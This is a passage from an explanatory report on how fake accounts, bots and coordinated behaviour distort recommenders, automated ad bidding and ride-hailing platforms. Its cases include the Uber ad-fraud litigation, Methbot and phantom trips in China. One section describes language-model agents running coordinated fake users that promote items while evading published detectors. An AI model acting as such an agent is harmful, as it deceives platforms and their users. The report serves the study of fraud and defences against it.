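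The accuracy scores for real users changed little, but their recommendations changed a great deal. About half of the items in a typical MovieLens list stayed the same, and almost none did in the Foursquare lists. The scores can stay steady because the test hides the last item each user chose and checks only how high the system ranks it. If that item stays in third place, the score stays the same even if the other 19 recommendations are new.

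The fake users may have caused only part of this change. In one MovieLens test, the overlap between the old and new lists was around 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the fake users amounted to 1% or 20%. If they were the main cause, twenty times as many should have made a clear difference. Training a neural network twice on the same data can also produce different lists, because training usually starts from random values. Betello does not report a second run without fake users, which would have shown how large this effect was.

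The fake users in these tests had no common target and did not noticeably promote anything. For instance, adding fake users who preferred popular films lowered the share of popular films in one dataset's recommendations from 5.73% to 5.68%.

A fake-profile campaign can also succeed with little change in a recommender's accuracy score, so monitoring accuracy alone can miss it. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) used fake profiles to promote one obscure film in a small MovieLens dataset. At a fake-profile rate of 20%, the success rate for getting the film into the top 20 rose from zero to 97%. The accuracy score fell only from 0.0293 to 0.0283, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

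An item can rise far in the ranking without anyone seeing it. At a rate of 5%, the film climbed about 1,250 places but still did not appear in the top 20.

### How promoted items reach real users

Li and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop with 200 users and 1,000 items, of which 40 were promoted. In each of 30 rounds, coordinated accounts interacted with the promoted items, and the system then updated its ranking and recommended ten items to every ordinary user. Those users' clicks, likes, comments and shares influenced the next round.

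The table shows how much the campaign raised the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations, in percentage points, compared with an identical simulation without it. The last column is for a ranking that combined popularity with personal interests, freshness and other signals.

| Data | Random order | Popularity ranking | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
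| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Fake activity cannot affect random recommendations because they ignore what users do, which also makes them nearly useless. The combined ranking was not reliably safer than ranking by popularity alone, and it was more vulnerable on news and films. Li and colleagues suggest that music was so vulnerable because people play the same artists repeatedly, but they did not test this explanation. When they increased the number of users to 1,000 without enlarging the campaign, its effect on music shrank.

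A more sophisticated recommender, which learned from the network of links between users and films, was much harder to manipulate. Li and colleagues promoted nine films in turn in a larger MovieLens dataset and retrained the recommender after the fake profiles had acted. The promoted film's share of recommendations barely rose with fake profiles at 15% or less, and rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points at 20% and about 3.5 points at 25%. Because a film can fill only one place in each list, a 3.5-point gain would put it in about a third of the lists if they had ten places, as in the main simulation. Profiles that rated only the promoted film had almost no effect at any of these percentages, because nothing connected them to real users' tastes.

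Among the defences, lowering the rank of items with suspiciously synchronised activity helped in every setting. Making the lists more varied often failed and sometimes increased the promoted items' share, because it could displace their competitors. The first defence would probably work less well on a real platform, because the simulation measured synchronisation without error. Li and colleagues also warn that fans, political movements and people responding to an emergency can act in sync for legitimate reasons.

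In the single-reviewer simulation by Fujisaki and Yang, two well-chosen ratings did more harm than ratings spread over many items. Later users magnified both distortions by paying more attention to highly rated items. The damage shrank considerably when 10% of users preferred items with low ratings. These users were better at stopping the worst item's rise than at helping the best item recover. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that platforms could give popularity less weight until an item has a minimum number of honest reviews.

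### Coordinated "Not Interested" clicks

False dislikes can also do damage, even in a system designed to protect users. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender that uses "Not Interested" clicks to keep unwanted videos below a set limit. The system estimates how likely each user is to reject each video and removes those above a risk threshold. It fills most of the gaps with videos the user has already watched without complaint. The system uses the same threshold for everyone and sets it from the average rejection rate.

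Suppose the limit is 2%, and 1% of users reject everything they see. Those users add one percentage point to the average, so the system has to keep everyone else's rate at about 1%. Ordinary users receive fewer unwanted videos, but they also lose many good ones. A small group has so much influence because genuine rejections are rare. The average rate was about 0.002% in the data De Toni and colleagues used from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

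In their tests, about 40 coordinated users, or 1% of the total, lowered the ranking quality for other users by up to 20%. In some runs, up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen. These are worst cases, in which the group knew the platform's internal risk scores. When 0.2% of users rejected a tenth of the videos they saw, ranking quality fell by about 10% if the group knew the scores and by about 2% if it relied on public like counts.

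The group could not suppress a chosen topic. Rejecting videos with a particular tag reduced that tag's visibility no more than rejecting the same number of videos at random, because the system uses only the number of videos users reject, not which ones.

De Toni and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each user, based only on that user's clicks. In the tests, this almost eliminated the repeated videos and restored much of the lost quality, while still meeting the limit on unwanted videos. It would also limit the effect of people who honestly reject many videos to their own recommendations. New users have no clicks yet, so the researchers suggest starting them with a default threshold or with that of similar or socially connected users. Using other users' thresholds would again let one account's clicks affect another's recommendations, so a platform would have to choose those users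 carefully.

### Fake users run by AI agents

Older attacks often gave every fake user a similar pattern of ratings, which made them easier to detect. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues tested fake users run by language models under a common coordinator that could change the campaign's approach as it ran. They used six public datasets of film ratings and product reviews and retrained several kinds of recommender from scratch on the altered data.

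In the smallest MovieLens dataset, the campaign raised the share of test users with an unpopular film in their top ten recommendations from 0.18% to 4.0%. The best earlier method reached about 1.4% with the same recommender. The dataset has fewer than a thousand users, so 4.0% is a few dozen people at most. On a larger film dataset, the share rose from 0.02% to 0.8%. Recommendations for genuine users otherwise stayed nearly as accurate as before, so monitoring accuracy would again have been a poor way to detect the campaign.

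The detection results may concern platforms more. Five published detectors found between 57% and 92% of the fake users from three earlier methods, but only 26% to 35% of those run by the coordinated agents. Only about a third of the accounts they flagged in the agents' campaigns were fake. Removing every flagged account would remove about two real users for each fake one and leave most of the fakes in place.

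Nguyen and colleagues measured promotion and detection separately, so the 4.0% figure does not show how much of the gain would remain if a platform deleted the accounts it found. The detectors looked for suspicious ratings and groups of users, but a real platform also has evidence that the public datasets lack, such as payments, devices and account age.

### From public datasets to live platforms

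Offline experiments are better at showing how an attack works than at predicting how large its effect will be. For example, popularity ranking is probably more exposed than random ranking on any platform, and accuracy scores can probably miss a promoted item. The percentages depend much more on the dataset. Under popularity ranking, the same campaign in *CoSimRec* added 3 points on news and 47 on music.

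One reason to expect smaller effects on large platforms is the number of fake accounts required. Taobao had around 500 million registered users in 2015, so fake accounts equal to 25% of that number would have meant 125 million. The job sites sold used accounts for 20 to 50 cents each, so that many would have cost at least $25 million, not counting any orders. Even 1% would have required five million accounts.

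But an attacker does not need a fixed share of the whole platform. A seller of violin strings competes for the attention of people who look at violin strings, and a few hundred fake accounts could be a large share of that group. This is the same effect as in the kettle example. An experiment that reports only the overall percentage of fake users can therefore make a narrow campaign look more expensive than it would be.

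Filtering should reduce the damage, but the evidence from Taobao suggests it may not work well. In 2014, nearly 98% of the identified sellers escaped punishment during the study. That figure is old, and it measures penalised sellers rather than deleted orders, so Taobao may have excluded some fake orders from its rankings without punishing anyone.

If a platform retrains its recommender before it finds the fake accounts, the new model learns from them. If it deletes the accounts first, retraining removes their false data, but the real clicks that the accounts led to remain, as in the eleven-click example. Most of the offline tests leave those clicks out. The experiments by Betello and by Nguyen and colleagues end with the new recommendations, before any real person has responded to them. De Toni and colleagues kept the recommender fixed and recalculated only the risk threshold. Li and colleagues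 included both retraining and responses, but they generated the responses with a formula that they had not calibrated to human behaviour.

A platform could measure the effect of fake accounts more directly from its own records. Once it has identified some fake accounts, it could train one model with their activity and one without it, then compare the recommendations for real users. It would also need to train a third model on the same data as one of the first two, to see how much recommendations change from retraining alone. This comparison would miss undetected fake accounts and the real clicks that the fakes had already influenced, but it would measure the effect of known fakes at the scale of a working service.

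## Fraudulent clicks and conversions in automated advertising

False users can make a film recommender show people the wrong films, but when they mislead advertising software, the advertiser also loses money, much of it to whoever supplied them. A website owner who can make bots look like promising customers will receive higher bids for the site's advertising space.

### How the software sets a bid

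Advertisers used to set a separate bid for each group of search words. With automated bidding, an advertiser states a goal and a limit, and the software works out a bid for each ad space. For example, an advertiser might ask for as many sign-ups as possible at an average cost of $40 or less. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, which sells this service, describe several versions of it in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024).

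The advertiser's website or app reports each conversion, and the advertising platform credits it to an earlier click or view of the ad, a step called attribution. A model learns from these records to predict the chance that a new click or view will lead to a conversion. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) describes a version that makes this prediction for every click, using the advertiser's past data. The software multiplies the chance by the value of a conversion to get the value of the click.

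The bid is this value times a multiplier. Aggarwal and colleagues show that, in auctions where bidders gain nothing by misstating what a space is worth to them, the best strategy uses the same multiplier for every space. The software lowers the multiplier when the budget is running out and can raise it when conversions cost less than the target. False conversions credited to one site can therefore raise bids on that site, by making it look more valuable, and across the whole campaign, by making its average cost per conversion look lower.

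### Bots that fill in forms

Suppose an insurance broker values a completed enquiry form at $40. On a small news site, 1,000 people click the broker's ad and ten complete the form. The conversion rate is 1%, so the software bids 40 cents per click. The site's owner then adds 200 bot clicks. The table shows the results if the bots only click, and if 20 of them also send in a form with invented details. The figures assume that the multiplier stays at one, the broker pays what the software bids, and the mix of visitors stays the same after the model has learned from it.

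| Visitors | Clicks | Forms | Estimated rate | Bid per click | Total cost | Cost per reported form | Cost per real form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | $0.40 | $400 | $40 | $40 |
| People, and bots that only click | 1,200 | 10 | 0.83% | $0.33 | $400 | $40 | $40 |
| People, and bots that also fill in forms | 1,200 | 30 | 2.50% | $1.00 | $1,200 | $40 | $120 |

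In the last row, the broker pays three times as much for each real enquiry, but the campaign report still shows the target cost of $40 per form. The broker would notice only by trying to contact the people listed on the forms.

Bots that only click do much less harm once the model has learned from their clicks. *Improving conversion rate prediction via self-supervised pre-training in online advertising* (2024) describes a model that treats clicks as negative examples and the conversions credited to them as positive ones, so fake clicks that never convert lower its estimated conversion rate. The broker at first overpays by $80 for 200 bot clicks at 40 cents each, and then its bid falls in line with the lower estimate. The lower bid also undervalues honest visitors to the site, at 33 cents instead of 40, so the broker may lose some of them to competitors.

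A higher bid can also reinforce itself. It wins more auctions on the site, and if the bots keep filling in forms, the new data appear to confirm that the site is valuable. With a lower bid, the broker wins fewer auctions there and so buys fewer bot clicks.

As in the eleven-click example, a few bots are enough to distort the estimated conversion rate, because real conversions are rare. Eleven bots that each click once and complete a form would supply more than half of the news site's completed forms and raise its estimated conversion rate from 1% to 2.08%.

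*Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) classifies ad fraud by whether the advertiser pays for views, clicks or conversions. Fraudsters can also fake only the click that gets credit for a genuine conversion. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) lists this manipulation of attribution among the main forms of ad fraud, and Uber accused its advertising partners of it.

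### Uber's app-installation campaigns

From 2015 to early 2017, Uber's agency Fetch Media, part of the advertising group Dentsu, hired advertising networks to persuade people to install the Uber app. Kevin Frisch, who ran this kind of marketing at Uber, did not at first see how fraud was possible because, by his account, Uber paid only when a new rider took a trip and paid with a real credit card. Wytlabs' *How Uber's advertising team combated ad fraud amid period of protest* reports a conference talk in which he explained that many of these real riders had never clicked an ad.

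The networks could exploit the rule that credited an installation to the last click on the phone. In click flooding, a network reports clicks from a huge number of phones and waits for some of their owners to install the app anyway. If 1% do so while the clicks are still eligible for credit, a million false clicks earn the network credit for 10,000 installations. At $20 per installation, a figure Frisch once used as an illustration, the network would collect $200,000. Click injection is more precise. An app already on the phone, such as a battery saver, detects that the owner is looking for Uber in the app store and registers an ad click just before the download.

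Both methods leave traces in detailed records. Click flooding produces unusually few installations per click, while injected clicks come suspiciously close to the download. Frisch's team assembled 48 billion rows of data and found a device that had supposedly clicked on Uber's ads 10,000 times. According to Tech.co's *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem*, Uber also saw people apparently click an ad and log in to the app two seconds later.

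Uber started looking into its advertising after it tried to remove its ads from the news site Breitbart in early 2017. The ads kept appearing, so Frisch cut off every network that might be placing them there. This reduced ad spending by about 10%, but sign-ups barely changed. Frisch described what followed in *Historic Ad Fraud at Uber with Kevin Frisch*, an episode of the podcast Marketing Today. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* quotes him as saying that Uber turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual spending "and basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs". Installations credited to ads fell, and those credited to no ad rose to replace them.

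Frisch's $100 million is probably the yearly rate of the spending that Uber stopped, not a sum it had already lost. Parker (2017), in *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'*, reported from court papers that Uber paid Fetch less than that in total, $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017. But a passage from Uber's complaint, quoted in indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, says that Uber was spending millions of dollars a week just before it stopped, and $2 million a week is $104 million a year. The same blog puts the eventual cut at $120 million, but Frisch's own words support only $100 million.

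### What the courts decided

Uber sued Fetch in September 2017 and sought about half of the $82.5 million. According to PYMNTS's *Uber Sues Fetch Media For Fraudulent Ads*, Fetch denied the claims and said it had advised Uber on how to reduce ad fraud. The National's *Uber is sued over payments by British mobile advertising agency* reported that Uber dropped this federal case in December, soon after it went to a new judge, and said it would pursue related claims in a state court. It also reported that Fetch had sued Uber for $19.7 million in unpaid invoices. Uber later withdrew its complaint against Fetch altogether, so the allegations never went to trial.

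In June 2019 Uber sued five advertising networks to which Fetch had passed $70 million. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes the complaint. One flashlight app reportedly had 54,735 daily users and 55,430 daily clicks on Uber's ads. Uber also alleged that when it suspended the campaigns in March 2017, paid installations fell and installations without an ad rose by almost exactly the same number. Tremor, which owned one of the networks, Taptica, paid $1.7 million to settle. Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020) noted that no court had found any wrongdoing.

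Uber's case against another network, Phunware, went furthest. Phunware sued Uber over unpaid invoices, and Uber responded with a claim that fraud had cost it $17 million. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that most of the installations credited to Phunware came from click flooding, that some web pages sent visitors to an app store without a click, and that Phunware used scripts to insert random app names into its reports of where the ads had run.

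On 12 August 2020 the court struck out Phunware's complaint and its defence. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says this was because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. The firm adds that the court then entered a default judgment, which is a ruling against a party that no longer has a defence. The court was punishing Phunware's conduct in the lawsuit, and no trial determined whether the fraud had taken place. Under Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020), Uber was to receive $6 million, and every party denied wrongdoing. Together with the Taptica payment, this brings the known settlements to $7.7 million.

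No court tested Frisch's account of the $100 million. It is still good evidence that most of the advertising was not bringing in riders, especially because paid and unpaid installations changed by matching amounts. But it compares Uber before and after the cut, while the #DeleteUber protest was affecting sign-ups. A recovery from the protest could have hidden some loss from cutting the ads.

It also does not show that the whole $100 million went to fraudsters. Some people may have clicked a genuine ad for an app they were about to install anyway. A former head of marketing data science at Uber said on the podcast Up Next with Gabriella Mirabelli that the company's large spending on Facebook ads was not driving growth either, a claim that does not depend on fraud.

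The accounts of the case describe people moving budgets and do not mention a bidding model that learned from the false clicks. But a model trained on the same records would probably have made the same mistake, because the records credited these networks with real, paying riders.

### Simulated people on simulated websites

Other fraudsters faked the audience as well. When a web page loads, an advertising exchange sends a description of the site and the visitor to the buyers' software, which has a fraction of a second to bid. The software cannot inspect the page in that time, so it relies heavily on the description.

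In November 2018 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment against eight men over two ad fraud schemes, known as Methbot and 3ve. According to prosecutors, the Methbot group rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres and used them to load ads on fabricated pages that posed as more than 5,000 real websites. Its programs simulated mouse movements and scrolling, stopped videos halfway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. The group also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them so that the servers looked like home computers. The 3ve group had less need to disguise its machines because it ran hidden browsers on ordinary people's computers, with access to more than 1.7 million that malware had infected.

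Prosecutors said businesses paid more than $7 million for Methbot's false ad views and more than $29 million for 3ve's. A jury in Brooklyn convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Two of the men behind 3ve pleaded guilty.

White Ops, the security firm that exposed Methbot, had estimated its income at $3 million to $5 million a day, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive. At that rate, Methbot would have earned the prosecutors' $7 million in less than three days. The two numbers probably measure different things, since prosecutors have to document payments, while a security firm can multiply the number of false views by a typical price. White Ops also sold bot detection, so it may have benefited from a high estimate.

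Both schemes sold views, which suited buyers who wanted their ads seen and did not check for sales. Software that learned from conversions would eventually have rated these visitors as worthless (as in the second row of the table), unless the bots had also faked conversions or taken credit for real ones.

The industry's response included ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. A buyer can check the file before paying for space on a supposed newspaper page. This makes simple impersonation harder, but *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* describes a newer practice, dark pooling, that makes a low-quality site's ad space indistinguishable from a better site's. The paper describes current measures against dark pooling as ineffective.

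### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Google does not publish an overall rate of invalid traffic. In November 2026 it added a panel to Google Ads that shows each advertiser how much money it saved by not being charged for invalid traffic, and how much Google credited back later. *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026) also reports that Google had reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads, such as false enquiry forms, by an average of 30% so far that year. The announcement gives no starting level, so it does not show how common invalid leads were before or after the reduction.

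Firms that sell detection publish invalid-click rates more freely. Lunio, which sells protection against such clicks, examined 414 million clicks on retailers' ads between October 2025 and June 2026. *AI Max Is Sending Retailers 72% More Invalid Traffic* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), a promotion for Lunio's report, puts the rate for Google Shopping ads at 7.51%. In campaigns using AI Max, a Google setting that lets software choose more of the searches an ad appears on, the rate rose from 2.46% to 5.28%. The rate for standard search campaigns in the same accounts fell, and the 72% in the title implies that it ended near 3.1%.

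Lunio also says that a 5% rate of invalid clicks costs a retailer with a $10 million budget about $500,000. This assumes that the retailer pays for every invalid click. Google does not charge for the ones it catches, so the loss would be smaller if its filters catch some of the same clicks as Lunio's.

Fraud0, which also sells detection, reports a much higher figure. According to iBusiness' *Jeder fünfte Websitebesuch ungültig* (2026), it classed about 21% of website traffic as invalid. Website visits include many that no one paid for, and not every automated visit is malicious, since search engines and AI agents working for real people also open pages.

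The most detailed outside audit is Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which uses data up to October 2024. Adalytics analyses advertising for large companies and began the work after some of them found that they had paid for ads shown to bots. It examined records of the ads received by three web crawlers that visit sites for harmless purposes such as research and security. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years.

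The crawlers received ads from thousands of brands, including some that appeared to be using bot-avoidance tools. A tool from Integral Ad Science, a verification company, labelled as human 17% of page views by openly declared bots and 77% of those by undeclared bots. These crawlers were not trying to pass as shoppers, so fraudsters' bots should be harder to catch. The audit started from visits already known to be automated, so it measures how often filters missed bots but cannot show what share of all advertising goes to them.

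### Why the loss estimates disagree

Estimates of the losses vary even more. Rich Kahn, the head of the detection firm Anura, said in Bigeye's *Ad Fraud Detection and Prevention with Rich Kahn* that fraudsters stole $125 billion of the $600 billion that companies spent on digital marketing in 2023. Anura extrapolated this figure from scans of its clients, and it typically finds 20% to 25% fraud in new clients. Companies that hire a fraud detector probably suspect a problem already, so their fraud rate may be higher than average. FiredUp!'s *How to Combat Ad Fraud with Rich Kahn* later gave a figure of $140 billion, applying about the same proportion to a larger market.

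*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* also repeats a high estimate for 2023, that fraud took nearly a quarter of all online advertising spending. But it puts that spending at just over $300 billion, half of Kahn's total, so the loss would be about $75 billion. Older estimates are often lower. Adalytics cites Juniper Research's figure of $51 million a day for 2019, or about $19 billion a year, which Juniper expected to reach $100 billion by 2023. Seer Interactive quotes an estimate of $6.5 billion to $19 billion from the research firm eMarketer.

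According to Sleeping Barber's *Ad Fraud*, Augustine Fou, a researcher who sells advertising analytics, disputes the industry's long-quoted 1% fraud rate. In 2019 he told AdExchanger that the legitimate supply of mobile advertising would be about a hundredth of what was then on sale, which would make about 99% of it fake.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose an ad receives 100 clicks, ten are invalid, and the platform catches six before billing. A firm that measures traffic will report a rate of 10%. The advertiser pays for 94 clicks, of which four are invalid, so about 4% of the bill is wasted. Some definitions also include accidental clicks by real people. Traffic scans can miss attribution fraud entirely when the phone and its owner are genuine, as in Uber's case.

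The rest comes from undetected fraud. Strict filters flag some real people as bots, lenient ones miss convincing bots, and outsiders have no record of which activity was really fake to check the results against. Companies that sell fraud detection benefit from high estimates, while advertising platforms benefit from low ones. This is a reason to trust a narrow count, such as Lunio's for retail clicks, more than any global total.

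### Whether bidding models have shifted towards bots

Most of the evidence that false conversions have led live bidding models to bid more for bot traffic comes from practitioners' reports. Fraud0 warns that bots can feed false signals to automated optimisation, and *Google Ads filters miss fake leads* (Rijo, 2026) makes the same point about false enquiry forms and Google's automated bidding. Neither source reports measurements of bids before and after the bots arrived. Rijo also notes that Google does not say in either of its help pages on the subject whether a conversion from an invalid click stays in the data its bidding software learns from.

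The closest direct evidence comes from accidental clicks on Yahoo's mobile apps. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018), researchers separated accidental clicks from deliberate ones by how long people stayed on the advertiser's page, using a cut-off for each app that was typically a little over two seconds. They then trained one click-prediction model on all clicks and another without the accidental ones, and split about 1.8% of the apps' live ad traffic between the two.

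The ads chosen by the filtered model had a 3.9% higher click rate and earned 0.2% more per thousand views. Accidental clicks had made some irrelevant ads look popular, so a working system had been showing them too often. This supports the general mechanism, but the model predicted clicks, not conversions. The mistaken clicks were also not fraudulent, and a bot could get past the filter by waiting three seconds.

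### Filtering, verification and switch-off experiments

Filtering before training is the most direct defence, but it has to remove a false click and its conversion together. If the broker's platform deleted the 200 bot clicks and kept the 20 false forms, the estimate would rise from 2.5% to 3%, and the bid from $1 to $1.20. Fraud may also be detected only after the model has trained on it. Rijo quotes Google as saying that most of its traffic checks happen after the ad appears, while the model in *Improving conversion rate prediction via self-supervised pre-training in online advertising* trains on each day's data. A platform that detects fraud weeks later must correct the old records and retrain, because refunding the advertiser does not change what the model has learned.

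Platforms have a stronger incentive to remove bad clicks from their training data than from advertisers' bills. At Yahoo, a model trained without accidental clicks slightly increased revenue, but not charging for those clicks would have lost the company more revenue than it would accept. The researchers instead proposed a discount based on each app's share of deliberate clicks compared with the best app's. On one app, an accidental click that normally cost $1 would cost 75 cents. The discounts reduced the loss of revenue by about 73% compared with dropping the charges.

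Advertisers can also check conversions before they report them. Google recommends reCAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots), email confirmation, and checks on the advertiser's own server. A stricter advertiser would report only completed sales, which are much more expensive to fake than form submissions.

The drawback is that the model has less data to learn from. If one in ten of the broker's real enquiries leads to a sale worth $400, then 1,000 clicks produce one sale on average and the correct bid is still 40 cents. But the next 1,000 clicks could easily produce no sales or two, and a model that relied on them alone would bid nothing or 80 cents. The broker would need about ten times as many clicks for an equally reliable estimate, and might wait weeks for each sale. Verification also does little against attribution fraud. Uber paid only for completed first trips, but this gave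 it little protection because the trips were real.

An advertiser can detect false credit by switching ads off, because this test does not rely on attribution records. The test is more convincing when the advertiser chooses at random where to stop. Suppose an app company keeps a network's ads running in ten cities and stops them in ten similar ones. Each city with ads has 1,000 installations, and the network claims credit for 400 of them, charging $20 for each. Each city without ads has 980. The ads therefore brought in about 20 people per city rather than 400, and the company paid about $400 for each.

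With numbers this small, chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 140 installations, so the observed gap of 200 could be mostly luck. But if the network's claim were true, the gap would be 4,000. A small experiment can therefore refute a greatly exaggerated claim even when it cannot measure the small real effect precisely.

Published examples are usually less careful. Fou describes a major hotel chain whose excellent reported returns disappeared when it switched off its campaigns for a week. People often take more than a week to plan a trip, so the test may have been too short to show every lost booking. Advertisers are reluctant to run long tests because they lose some genuine customers during them.

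As Tech.co points out, fraud can be impossible to distinguish from a campaign that does not work, and a switch-off test cannot separate them either. The distinction matters less for setting bids than it does in court. Because only 20 of every 400 installations credited to this network were additional, the app company could set its bidding software to value each one at 5% of the previous amount. The bids would fall accordingly, whether the other 380 people had clicked an ineffective ad or no ad at all.

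## Phantom trips and withheld supply in ride-hailing

Uber was paying for riders its advertising had not brought in, and at the same time it was paying drivers in China for trips without passengers. It had pledged to spend $1 billion on expanding there in 2015, and part of the money went on free rides and driver bonuses. A bonus could be three times the fare, according to *One driver explains how he's helping rip off Uber* (2015), a Bloomberg report in the Macau Daily Times.

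### Nurses, patients and injections

A driver who wanted a false trip (a "patient") went to an invitation-only online forum and asked a professional booker (a "nurse") for an "injection". The nurse used software to place a ride request near the driver's car. The driver accepted the request and drove the route alone, while the nurse watched remotely, confirmed the trip and paid Uber. The driver then repaid the nurse the fare plus a fee of 10 yuan (about $1.60).

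Suppose the fare was 30 yuan and the bonus 90. Leaving aside Uber's commission, the driver received 120 yuan, gave the nurse 40 and kept 80. Without a bonus, the driver would have lost the 10-yuan fee.

Some drivers combined false trips with real ones. China Daily interviewed one of them, Wang Xiangyu, for *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015). He accepted a nurse's fake booking on Uber and then a real passenger from Didi Kuaidi, the market leader. He drove the passenger while pretending to drive the nurse, and collected bonuses from both companies. The nurse paid with a 50-yuan coupon that Uber gave to new passengers, and she asked for half of it.

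Drivers could also fake trips without a nurse. For about 2,000 yuan they could buy a modified phone that created several passenger accounts, then request a ride as a passenger and accept it as the driver. Ready-made accounts cost 15 yuan each, and a salesman on Taobao told China Daily that his shop had sold more than 15,000 in a month. In 2016 the technology site Motherboard described software that sent Uber the coordinates of a moving car while the driver stayed at home.

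### Estimates from 3% to 40%

In June 2015 Uber told Bloomberg that fraud made up less than 10% of its bookings in China. In July, several media reports put phantom trips at 30 to 40% of the company's million daily bookings. Uber's spokeswoman replied that its detection system had found about 3%, and that the company hoped to reduce that to below 0.5% within two months.

Uber's 3% figure covers only the fraud it detected. If the true rate was 30%, its system was catching one phantom trip in ten. It could have missed that many because many of these trips involved a real car, a plausible route and a fare that somebody had paid. Uber also had some reason not to search thoroughly, since a high trip count impressed investors, as Motherboard pointed out.

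The press estimate is no more reliable. China Daily repeated it without explaining how it was calculated, and Bloomberg had found no reliable estimates a few weeks earlier. Uber's costs provide a rough check. China Daily calculated that 30,000 fake trips a day could cost Uber more than 2.7 million yuan, or 90 yuan each. At that price, 300,000 fake trips a day would cost about $1.6 billion a year, well over the $1 billion Uber had pledged for China. Either the 30% estimate was too high or the average fake trip cost much less than 90 yuan. A lower cost is quite likely, because the same article says Uber had cut its bonus per trip from 50 yuan to 30.

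### False trips in forecasts and bonuses

Ride-hailing platforms use past orders to predict how many cars each part of a city will need. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Vehicle Dispatching in Dynamic Car-Hailing* (2021) describes a system that uses historical records to forecast orders by district and time of day, and assigns drivers based on those forecasts. Platforms can also send idle cars to a district before requests arrive, and *Spatio-Temporal Demand Prediction for Food Delivery Using Attention-Driven Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites reductions of up to 15–50% in average waiting times from this practice.

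If 30% of recorded orders were false, only 700 of a district's 1,000 recorded orders would be real, and a platform that prepared for 1,000 would send about 43% too many cars. If 3% were false, the excess would also be about 3%, too little to notice among ordinary daily changes.

The location of false orders matters as well as their number. A nurse places the request next to a driver who has no passenger, so false orders tend to appear where there are already too many cars. A forecast trained on them would send more drivers to these places, where they would find few passengers and have more reason to ask for an injection.

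False trips also make bonuses look more effective. Suppose a bonus of 30 yuan per trip raises the evening's trips in a district from 1,000 to 1,300. The platform pays 39,000 yuan for 300 extra trips, or 130 yuan each. If 250 of the extra trips are phantoms, each real extra trip costs 780 yuan. Software that compared districts by the cost per recorded extra trip would direct more bonus money to the places with the most fraud. Motherboard's main source, a former Didi driver, said rush hours with high bonuses were particularly lucrative for injections.

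These effects on forecasts and bonuses are inferences from how the systems work. The reporters in 2015 did not have access to Uber's models, but they documented more direct harm. Liu Quanfeng, an honest driver, told China Daily that he had received 31 bookings in a week but picked up only 11 passengers, because people making fake orders cancelled the rest. Uber withheld subsidies from drivers whose cancellation rate exceeded 55%, and Liu's was about 65%. The fake orders had therefore corrupted a measure that Uber used to decide who received subsidies.

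Uber banned drivers it caught and worked with Taobao to close the shops that sold modified phones, but many of the larger sellers came back under new names or moved to the messaging service WeChat. Didi had usually matched riders with the nearest car, which let a nurse select a driver by booking from the right street corner. It began to rely mainly on drivers' ratings instead, so a nurse could no longer be sure of reaching the driver who had paid. Lower bonuses reduced the incentive to fake trips. In the 30-yuan example, a bonus of less than 10 yuan would not have covered the nurse's fee.

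### Drivers who log off together

Drivers can also mislead a platform by turning off their apps. When requests exceed the free drivers in an area, the platform temporarily raises the fare, which is called a *surge*. It counts only drivers whose app is on, so if enough of them turn it off at once, the software registers a shortage even though the cars have not moved.

Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Henfridsson, researchers at the University of Warwick and New York University, found drivers discussing this in 2017. They interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on an online forum. In an exchange that Warwick Business School published, one driver told others to stay logged off until surge pricing began. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

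This is good evidence that drivers talked about log-offs, but not that the log-offs raised fares. Sekani Wright, a driver in Los Angeles, rejected the study in his column *Your Private Driver*. He wrote that he had never seen more than a few dozen of the city's thousands of drivers commit to switching off. He argued that other drivers would pick up the waiting customers, that riders could wait a few minutes for the surge to pass, and that the surge would end as soon as the missing drivers returned. He also accused the researchers of misunderstanding how Uber paid its drivers, but the alleged error concerned shared rides and has little bearing on the forum exchange.

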